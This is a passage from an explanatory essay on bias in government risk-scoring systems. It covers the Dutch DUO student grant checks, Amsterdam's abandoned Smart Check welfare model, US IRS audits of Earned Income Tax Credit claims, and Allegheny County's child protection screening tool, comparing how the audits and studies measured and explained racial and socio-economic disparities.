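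They excluded students in the "unknown" category, ran the tool on 80 per cent of the remaining 214,599 and kept the other 20 per cent to test the differences between clusters. Without this separation, a tool that looks for differences would tend to find some by chance.

| Cluster in the 2014 data | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
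| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool produced the first three columns on its own. The researchers then added the last one from the official statistics to check whether the cluster with the most high ratings also had the most students from non-European families.

The tool succeeded, but the test was fairly easy. It sorted students by education, age and distance, the same three facts DUO used to calculate the scores, so it was bound to recover much of the formula. Anyone with the points table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highly. It is harder to recognise that these students often come from migrant families, which requires outside knowledge. The cluster boundaries also depend on the settings, since an earlier run by Algorithm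 Audit produced a top cluster of 27,196 students, all at the higher vocational levels. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish discrimination and recommend it as a starting point for human experts. The tool also examined only the ratings, so it could not have detected the larger bias in the choice of whom to visit.

### Apology and compensation

Journalists, not auditors, uncovered the problem. In 2023, lawyers told them that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. The lawyers' clients were not a random sample, but DUO found the figure alarming enough to stop using the profile to select students.

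In March 2024, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. After the second audit in May, Dijkgraaf wrote that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government announced a €61 million compensation plan. In October, a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*.

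The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had broken data protection law. DataGuidance reports that DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The regulator, quoted in PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, explained that people tend to think of discrimination in terms of origin or religion and overlook other unjustified distinctions. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. The formula does seem to have discriminated by socio-economic status, since it gave vocational students a higher score than university students of the same age at the same distance, without good evidence that they misused the grant more.

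### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another scandal. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city set out to openly build a fair and ethical model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, reports that the city handed over code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. The journalists had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere.

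The model, called Smart Check, was meant to replace the first screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers had been checking applications for mistakes and passing worrying ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to be less biased than caseworkers and get better results.

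Smart Check calculated a score from 15 facts about each applicant and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The data included addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. Gender, ethnicity and nationality were not inputs, but the designers knew other facts could act as proxies for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input so that people can see what raised or lowered a score.

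The training data came from past investigations, which caused two problems. Caseworkers had relied partly on subjective judgement when labelling applications as worth investigating, so the model could learn their prejudices. In addition, more than half of the training examples had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

### The first bias and the attempt to correct it

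The city first tried Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

There is more than one way to measure a wrongful flag, however. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

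| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure understates the problem for applicants who have done nothing wrong. On the third measure, these applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. The second measure shows a smaller gap because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had done nothing wrong, so there were fewer people to flag wrongly.

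To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training example counted. Suppose the records cover 100 applicants with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western nationality, and 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are labelled as worth investigating. One standard method counts each labelled Western case 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times, so that each group contributes 50 labelled cases. It swaps these weights for cases without the label. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted records, and the model is less likely to favour inputs that act as proxies for nationality.

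The city's correction worked on the old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between nationalities had grown when it measured wrongful flags as a share of everyone flagged, a familiar trade-off between different kinds of bias. The model had already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city could in principle have avoided this second effect, but it had corrected only for nationality.

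### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Smart Check also failed at its main task. It mostly led to more investigations, and these were hardly more likely to be justified than the ones caseworkers had chosen. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use and shows that it had gone through privacy, human rights and ethical assessments. Those assessments did not prevent the failure, although regularly measuring results probably made it easier to see.

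Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on records in which more than half of the cases were suspicious. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The reason the bias changed direction is less clear. The city had balanced its old records, but the people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those in the records, and with only three months of data, some of the change could be due to chance.

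The caseworkers' screening was also biased. Women were more likely than men to be investigated needlessly, and people with only Dutch nationality seemed more likely to be investigated needlessly than people with another nationality. The original model had therefore been worse than the caseworkers for migrants, while the pilot was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers. Nobody could compare the size of the pilot's biases with the caseworkers' over the same period, because Smart Check had completely replaced manual screening.

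The journalists' evidence has limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and gave the journalists the totals. It also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### Did the repair make things worse?

Benjamin warns that attempts to fix bias can fail or deepen it. Smart Check looks like a good example of what she calls technological benevolence. The city corrected one kind of unfairness, by one measure, and the improvement did not last once real people applied. Parents were worse off even in the tests. Her complaint that designers define fairness too narrowly fits these facts well.

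They fit her larger argument about racial inequality less well. In the pilot, applicants without Dutch nationality were less likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, so the disadvantage that the repair was meant to remove did not return. The pilot seems to have most clearly harmed the people who faced extra investigations that summer. The city then stopped the pilot, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an appearance of fairness protects a system from challenge. DUO's profile fits that idea better. Its three criteria looked so ordinary that they stayed in open use for more than ten years, and even a review prompted by the childcare benefits scandal covered only direct discrimination.

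Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. In a copy of the article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they contrast two views of Smart Check. De Koning, a city official, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart, a critic of the project, saw a threat to welfare recipients' rights that no technical change could fix. Error rates cannot settle this disagreement, because someone may reasonably object to being scored at all. The Max Planck Society describes a study of benefit recipients in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI.

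Both cases can also be read more favourably, as showing that measurement exposed biases that human selection would have hidden. Amsterdam compared its caseworkers' treatment of women and men to get a standard for judging the model. At DUO, auditors could use the stored risk scores to compare students with the same rating, and they found that staff chose very unevenly between them. If staff had picked students from an unscored list, the auditors could still have found the overall disparity, but not how much of it came from the staff's choices.

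This reading is persuasive about what records make possible, but less so about what agencies do with them. DUO had its scores for more than ten years without checking them for this kind of bias. Lighthouse Reports similarly found that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Software makes bias easier to measure, but someone still has to decide to measure it, and in DUO's case it took journalists to prompt that decision.

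### An audit of a whole recruitment process

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), a Spanish audit, shows how much testing for bias depends on the records. It examined Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which uses a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

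Overall, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.4 per cent of women and 9.5 per cent of men, and full-time jobs showed a similar gap. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data, although they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. That may be a fault in the data rather than exclusion.

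As with DUO, testing only one step would have missed much of the disparity. DUO's records allowed auditors to separate the software's ratings from employees' choices, but in Barcelona the vendor would not reveal how its platform matched candidates to vacancies, and staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell could therefore show at which steps women fared worse, but not whether the software, the staff or differences between the candidates were responsible.

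## Why US tax audits fell more often on Black taxpayers

DUO's auditors could get figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race, so researchers had to estimate it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

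The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They also had data from almost 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, a small area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Suppose a woman's first name is three times as common among Black Americans as among others, her surname is twice as common, and Black Americans are four times as likely as others to live in her area. About 12.2 per cent of the population is Black, so the odds that she is Black are 0.139 to 1 before considering her name and area. Multiplying by 3, 2 and 4 gives odds of 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77 per cent.

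This method assumes that, among people of the same race, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. If Black people with distinctive names tend to live in mainly Black areas, the method partly counts the same evidence twice.

The researchers turned the probabilities into audit rates in two ways. One was weighting, which counts the woman in the example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. Weighting can hide a real disparity. Suppose 500 Black and 500 other taxpayers all have an estimated 50 per cent probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 15 of the first group and 5 of the second. Weighting splits the 20 audits equally and finds no difference.

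The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against taxpayers' probability of being Black, then reads off the rates at 0 and 100 per cent. This can exaggerate the disparity if people with distinctively Black names or in mainly Black areas are audited more often for another reason, such as lower income.

| Method | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
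| Weighting | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 |
| Fitted line | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |

The researchers checked whether the true gap lay between these results by matching 1.6 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where people had stated their own race. Weighting understated the gap and the fitted line overstated it. The gap in audit rates based on stated race was 0.84 percentage points, or 1.28 points after the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the country. Both figures fall between the national estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 points.

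The result from matched voter records is reassuring because it does not depend on guessing anyone's race. Registered voters whose names and addresses match tax records may differ from other taxpayers, but less complete matches in six other states gave similar results. The researchers also found comparable disparities in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

### Low-paid workers and cheap letters

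Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a tax benefit for low-paid workers. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the IRS pays them the difference. In 2014, 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed it and received an average of $2,122. The maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

Claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, whatever their race, were more than four times as likely as other taxpayers to face an audit, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it. Black claimants were also audited much more often than other claimants. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*, Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of the claims and received 43 per cent of the audits. By one calculation, Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70 to 73 per cent of the overall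 disparity to this gap among claimants, although other methods give figures from 32 to 83 per cent.

The IRS checks EITC claims partly because about a quarter of spending on the credit goes to people who are not entitled to it or get too much. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that many of these payments result from honest mistakes about complicated rules. The checks also stem from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement.

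Above all, EITC returns are cheap to audit. A typical return has few items to verify, and the IRS can write to ask for proof that a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year. It conducted 94 per cent of its EITC audits by post, at an average cost of $23 in examiners' time for returns without substantial business income. The audits take much more of the taxpayer's time. Elzayn and colleagues use an estimate of 30 hours' work for a postal audit, a clear example of administrative burden. In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the IRS also withheld the refund until it finished. Claimants who did not reply usually lost the credit.

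Software called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, and no person reviewed its selections. It combines fixed rules with risk scores and uses records of births and child custody. FedScoop reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, classifies the system as "first-wave AI" because it encodes expert knowledge.

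### How the goal decides who gets audited

The Dependent Database was designed to find people who claimed credits they were not entitled to, rather than those who underpaid the most tax.

A warehouse worker lives with her boyfriend and his daughter. She helps support the girl and claims $4,000 in credits for her, but the rules do not let her claim an unmarried partner's child. A self-employed builder earns $75,000 and declares $20,000. The false figure makes him look poor enough for $2,000 in credits and saves him $13,000 in tax.

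| | Warehouse worker | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Credits wrongly claimed | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Other tax underpaid | $0 | $13,000 |
| Total underpaid | $4,000 | $15,000 |
| Who gets the only audit if the goal is wrongly claimed credits? | Yes | No |
| Who gets the only audit if the goal is total tax underpaid? | No | Yes |

This choice can affect racial disparities even if nobody knows either person's race. Judging by the random audits, about 27 per cent of Black EITC claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants. The researchers did not investigate why, but they suggest lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute, since the rules suit married parents better than unmarried couples. Very large amounts of undeclared business income were more common among non-Black claimants.

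Much of the racial disparity in US tax audits came from the choice of what to predict, whereas DUO's formula used facts about students, such as their level of education, as proxies.

### Simulating other goals

Ordinary audit records could not show what would happen under a different goal, because they leave out the errors of people the IRS never checked. The random audits solved this problem because examiners had gone through those returns almost line by line, whether or not they looked suspicious.

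Elzayn and colleagues used the EITC returns among them to train two models, one to predict wrongly claimed credits and the other to predict total tax underpaid. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They ranked the returns by each prediction and selected the top 1.45 per cent, matching the real audit rate for EITC claimants. They also ranked the returns by the actual errors, as if the IRS could predict perfectly.

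| Goal and method | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underpayment found per year | Cost in examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Wrongly claimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Total tax underpaid, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
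| Total tax underpaid, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

By the weighting method, the actual IRS audit rates were about 3.0 per cent for Black claimants and 1.04 per cent for others. The model that predicted wrongly claimed credits produced audit rates very close to these. This is indirect evidence, because the details of the real selection process are confidential. Together with the official purpose of the Dependent Database, though, it makes a strong case that the goal of finding wrongly claimed credits was an important cause of the disparity.

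Selecting audits by total tax underpaid reversed the disparity, making non-Black claimants almost four times as likely as Black claimants to be audited. This also fails to give every group equal audit rates. A better test may be whether people who underpay by the same amount are equally likely to be audited. The IRS's actual system failed that test because it audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpayment.

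Even if the IRS had known exactly who had wrongly claimed credits, the audit rate for Black claimants would still have been 1.08 percentage points higher than for other claimants, compared with an actual gap of 1.96. The goal of catching wrongly claimed credits can therefore explain a little over half of the gap among claimants. Errors in prediction probably explain some of the rest. For example, the birth records of children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack information about the father, so software could less easily confirm that a man was claiming his own child. The gap was especially large among unmarried men with dependants, at more than four percentage points.

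GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes another weakness in how the IRS chose audits. The IRS judged its selection partly by how often audits changed the tax bill, but it counted an audit as a change if the taxpayer did not reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Because the agency used past results to plan new audits, it risked treating silence as evidence of error and creating a feedback loop that targeted people who do not answer letters, even if their claims were correct.

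### Why a fairer goal costs more

In the simulations, using the model for total tax underpaid turned up about $1.8 billion more than using the model for credits, and cost an extra $121 million. The $1.8 billion is the difference in what examiners would say people owed, before any appeals or failures to pay.

The comparison also assumes that the IRS can still carry out about 410,000 audits. If it chose returns to find the most underpaid tax, 93 per cent of the audits would involve substantial business income, at an average cost of $370 each. The $13 million spent on the credit audits would pay for only about 35,000 of these. Each would have to yield around $65,000 to raise as much as the credit audits, but the average in the simulation was about $10,000. If the researchers' higher cost estimates are right, the break-even amount falls to about $23,000, which the most productive audits might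 reach.

An agency on a fixed budget therefore has a reasonable financial argument for cheap letters, if it ignores the 30 hours that each recipient spends on one. The agency could also make a partial change. When the researchers kept the share of business audits at its existing level, aiming for total tax underpaid still produced a smaller disparity than the real system.

### The response of the IRS

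In May 2023, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. He stressed that the IRS did not consider race when selecting returns and that any estimate by race was very uncertain. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its internal work had validated the general findings. A subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) later wrote that IRS and Treasury research had confirmed the disparities. That research is useful support but not fully independent, because it also relied on estimated race.

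In the September letter, the IRS promised far fewer audits by mail of the EITC and some other credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and planned to test two new ways of selecting returns.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for the IRS, confirmed that the agency had significantly reduced EITC audits. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database. It had two machine learning pilots as well. One was a model that would compete with the database's existing rules. The other, which began in August 2024, looked for false business expenses on returns that claimed the EITC or similar credits. The IRS followed up on these returns by post, which might make business audits cheaper.

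Even when the IRS audits fewer people, the remaining audits can be just as unequal. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results on the disparity yet and had not set measurable goals for reducing it. The agency agreed to monitor, every year, the demographics of the people it selected for audit. It had also accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate its success rate without the audits in which the taxpayer did not respond. GAO still listed all six as open after updates in January 2025.

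The IRS then lost many of the people who might have done more demanding audits. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026), or nearly a third, according to Cohn's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (2026). CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as thousands of auditors and other employees left.

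By October 2026, the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had hardly changed and was in line with historical levels. In Heckman's *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (2026), TIGTA notes that the staff cuts were rapid and that many experienced employees left, so the loss of experience may matter more than the number of staff lost. The agency's chief was also promoting an "AI-first IRS". Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that the IRS uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. With fewer experienced examiners, the agency may find automated letters about credits even more attractive.

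### A racial disparity with a remedy inside the system

The audits are good evidence for Benjamin's claim that a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The software had no data on race, and Elzayn and colleagues are confident that it did not treat identical EITC returns differently because of race, yet its results were very unequal. The audits also help to answer Forman's objection that accounts of racial injustice can neglect class, because Black taxpayers seemed to face more audits than others across the income distribution.

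The audit evidence is difficult to reconcile with McQuillan's claim that AI discriminates because of its core technical operations. The two prediction models used the same kind of algorithm and the same returns, but one selected Black claimants far more often than other claimants, while the second selected them far less often. More capable AI would not necessarily reduce the harm either, since even perfect prediction of wrongly claimed credits left Black claimants almost twice as likely as others to be audited.

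McQuillan could fairly reply that the goal was political. Congress did not force the IRS to prioritise wrongly claimed credits over other underpaid tax, and the agency chose a goal that made low-paid workers cheap to pursue. But then the problem is a decision that officials can change without abandoning the software.

The simulations kept the number of EITC audits fixed, so they don't show whether the IRS should audit low-paid workers so much more often than other taxpayers. They also assumed the eligibility rules would stay the same. Under the new goal, the warehouse worker would be less likely to get a letter, but she would still have no right to claim for a child she helps to raise unless Congress changed the rules.

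## Child protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate a family for child neglect. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since August 2016 and which was the first of its kind in child welfare. The decision is made by a person, unlike at the IRS, where software selected most of the low-income returns that were audited and no one reviewed its selections. Researchers have studied both the score and how staff use it.

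### From a phone call to a score

When a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour calls to report a concern about a child, the county must investigate if the report alleges abuse as state law defines it. Most reports are mainly about neglect, and the county's call screeners can decide not to investigate these. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that screeners could already look up a family's records before 2016, but had little guidance on how to use them and hardly ever learned what happened to the families afterwards.

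The screener now reads the allegation and the records, then runs the tool. The tool draws on linked public records about the people in the report, including earlier child protection cases, court and jail records, and the child's birth record, but does not use race as an input. For each child in the household, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

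If any score is 18 or more and the report includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" label instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. For low scores in households without young children, the tool recommends no investigation, but screeners can override this freely. In all other cases, screeners see the number and decide for themselves. The county has changed the thresholds over the years. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

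*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, illustrates the household label with an example. Three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report to child protection services concerns the youngest. The screener sees the family labelled high-risk because of the eldest child's score. Even a score of 20 means only that a child is in the top 5 per cent of estimated risk, and courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score from their homes.

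The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. This is misleading because the model predicts removal from home, which is only a proxy for harm. Some children suffer harm that no agency discovers, and a court can remove a child by mistake. Removal also depends on the agency's own decisions, so its past decisions affect what the model learns and could create a feedback loop.

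### Eubanks and the digital poorhouse

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made Allegheny one of her main cases in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argues that American welfare agencies have built a "digital poorhouse", a successor to the nineteenth-century county institutions where poor people had to accept confinement and supervision to get help. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) summarises the digital version as a surveillance infrastructure made up of automated screening, risk scores and data sharing between agencies.

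She objects that the Allegheny tool has more data on families who use public services than on richer families. Suppose two mothers become dependent on painkillers. One pays for a private clinic and hires a nanny. The other goes to a publicly funded clinic and asks the county for help with her children. Only the second mother's treatment can appear in the county's records, so only hers can raise a score.

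The data on mental health and addiction treatment came from public agencies and probably left out families who used private care. In the version of the model the ACLU examined, a record of such treatment could raise the score. When the ACLU compared people who were identical on every other input, those whose alleged abuser had a record scored up to three points higher. A parent who knew this might reasonably hesitate to seek treatment.

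It is harder to say how much this matters among reported families. In the ACLU's data, 97 per cent of Black households and 80 per cent of other households had at least one record of eligibility for public benefits. A record this common does little to distinguish one reported family from another. Much of the difference between rich and poor must therefore arise earlier, when somebody decides whether to call the hotline. A direct test of Eubanks's charge would compare rich and poor families whose children were in similar danger and count how often the model failed to flag each group. The main studies of the tool have focused on race instead.

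Screeners could consult the same records before the tool was introduced, so the tool did not create the imbalance in them. But a busy screener might have overlooked an old jail record or decided that it no longer mattered, whereas the model uses it every time. This is a fairly clear example of software strengthening something a bureaucracy could already do.

### Records that never expire

The ACLU analysed referrals from 2010 to 2014 with a version of the model in use in 2021. When each child kept an individual score, the scores of Black and other children were distributed similarly, except at the extremes. Under the household rule, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of others. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so family size did not explain the difference.

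Some inputs record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and a family can do nothing to remove these records. Among Black households, 65 per cent had a jail record and 27 per cent had a probation record, compared with 40 and 9 per cent of other households.

The auditors retrained the model without these permanent records and the similar ones for public benefits. Its accuracy, measured as the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could apparently drop this information with almost no loss of accuracy by its own measure. The racial gap in recommended investigations also shrank only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points among reports that named at least five people, presumably because the remaining inputs contained much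 of the same information.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

A label applied more often to Black families could be expected to widen the racial gap in investigations, but its effect depends on how often screeners followed it and what they would have done without it.

Cheng and colleagues studied these decisions in 2022, and the county then sent them a corrected dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with the new data. The table shows the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, when it had a choice.

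| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers therefore made decisions with a much smaller racial gap than the score would have produced alone. The original data had shown the same pattern, with a gap of 9 points for the workers and 20 for the score. But the last row describes a policy the county never adopted, investigating every child the researchers classed as high risk. That would have led to more investigations of both Black and white children, which makes the gaps harder to compare. The workers' disparity was also smaller when measured as a ratio. They selected Black children 1.16 times as often as white children, while the score alone would have selected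 them 1.36 times as often.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a social worker considering a report while one of the researchers sat alongside. A relative had alleged that a couple were using cocaine in a filthy house and had left their one-year-old alone. The couple's records showed past drug problems. A visit had found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father who had a job, but he said he was using drugs again. A score from 1 to 20 can convey little of this. According to the ACLU, screeners sometimes disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected poverty. They often had to guess why a score was high, because the tool does not show which facts raised it.

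The first two rows of the table show that the gap hardly changed from what it was in workers' decisions before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues made the same comparison over a longer period, using almost 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points smaller afterwards.

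The gap narrowed most among families with the highest scores, falling by 6.0 points from 9.2. This helps reconcile the result with the ACLU's figures. More Black families reach the high-risk threshold, but before the tool, screeners had dismissed reports about high-scoring white families more often than reports about high-scoring Black families. A default that applies to both groups reduces that difference. The overall gap later widened somewhat, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted.

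Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about half, or 1.7 percentage points. They checked this against abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, but the result is statistically weak. Serious misses, meaning reports that the county did not investigate but that were followed by a removal within six months, also became rarer. They fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of reports for white families and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black families.

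Some other change in 2016 could account for the result of this before-and-after comparison, although the researchers found no consistent earlier trend that would explain it. Two of the three researchers built the tool for the county and have interests in a data analytics company, as they disclose. Other studies partly support their finding. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children. An evaluation that the county commissioned found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The evidence suggests that the tool did not widen the gap and probably narrowed it a little.

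The evidence on accuracy is less certain. In the original analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the score alone was right for 51 per cent of children, and workers using the score were right for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the workers were right more often, at 50.4 per cent against 48.4 per cent for the score alone. Because the result reversed when researchers cleaned the data differently, it is weak evidence for either side. The analysis also judges accuracy by whether children were later removed from their homes, while the workers were trying to judge something broader.

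A screening tool can do little about who gets reported. Black people are 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but half of the neglect reports involve a Black child. If screeners treated every report alike, half of the resulting investigations would still involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children at the same risk of future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of that disparity.

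### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers discuss each report. In a trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly selected the households whose scores teams could see. Teams did not have to look at the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

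The researchers measured children's later hospital visits, which do not depend on the child protection agency's own decisions. Access to the score reduced injury admissions by 21 per cent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index that combined six kinds of visits linked to maltreatment also improved, and that improvement was statistically significant.

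Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. A plausible explanation is that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this, but only indirectly.

The results on race are striking but uncertain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups may have had as few as 23 after the researchers divided them by score and by access to the tool. With groups that small, chance may well have exaggerated the 60-point difference.

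The Colorado and Allegheny studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things. The hypothetical gap of 17.9 points is relevant to a county that wants to replace its screeners with a score, while the trial and the results after 2016 are more relevant to a county that wants to give its screeners a score. Neither county can be sure of getting the same result. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, points out that most studies of risk scores cover a single jurisdiction, and success does not always carry over even within one county. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found no evidence that racial gaps in services narrowed after Allegheny introduced another algorithm to decide who gets housing help. One reason was that clients with poor data still went through a separate survey.

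### When human discretion helps

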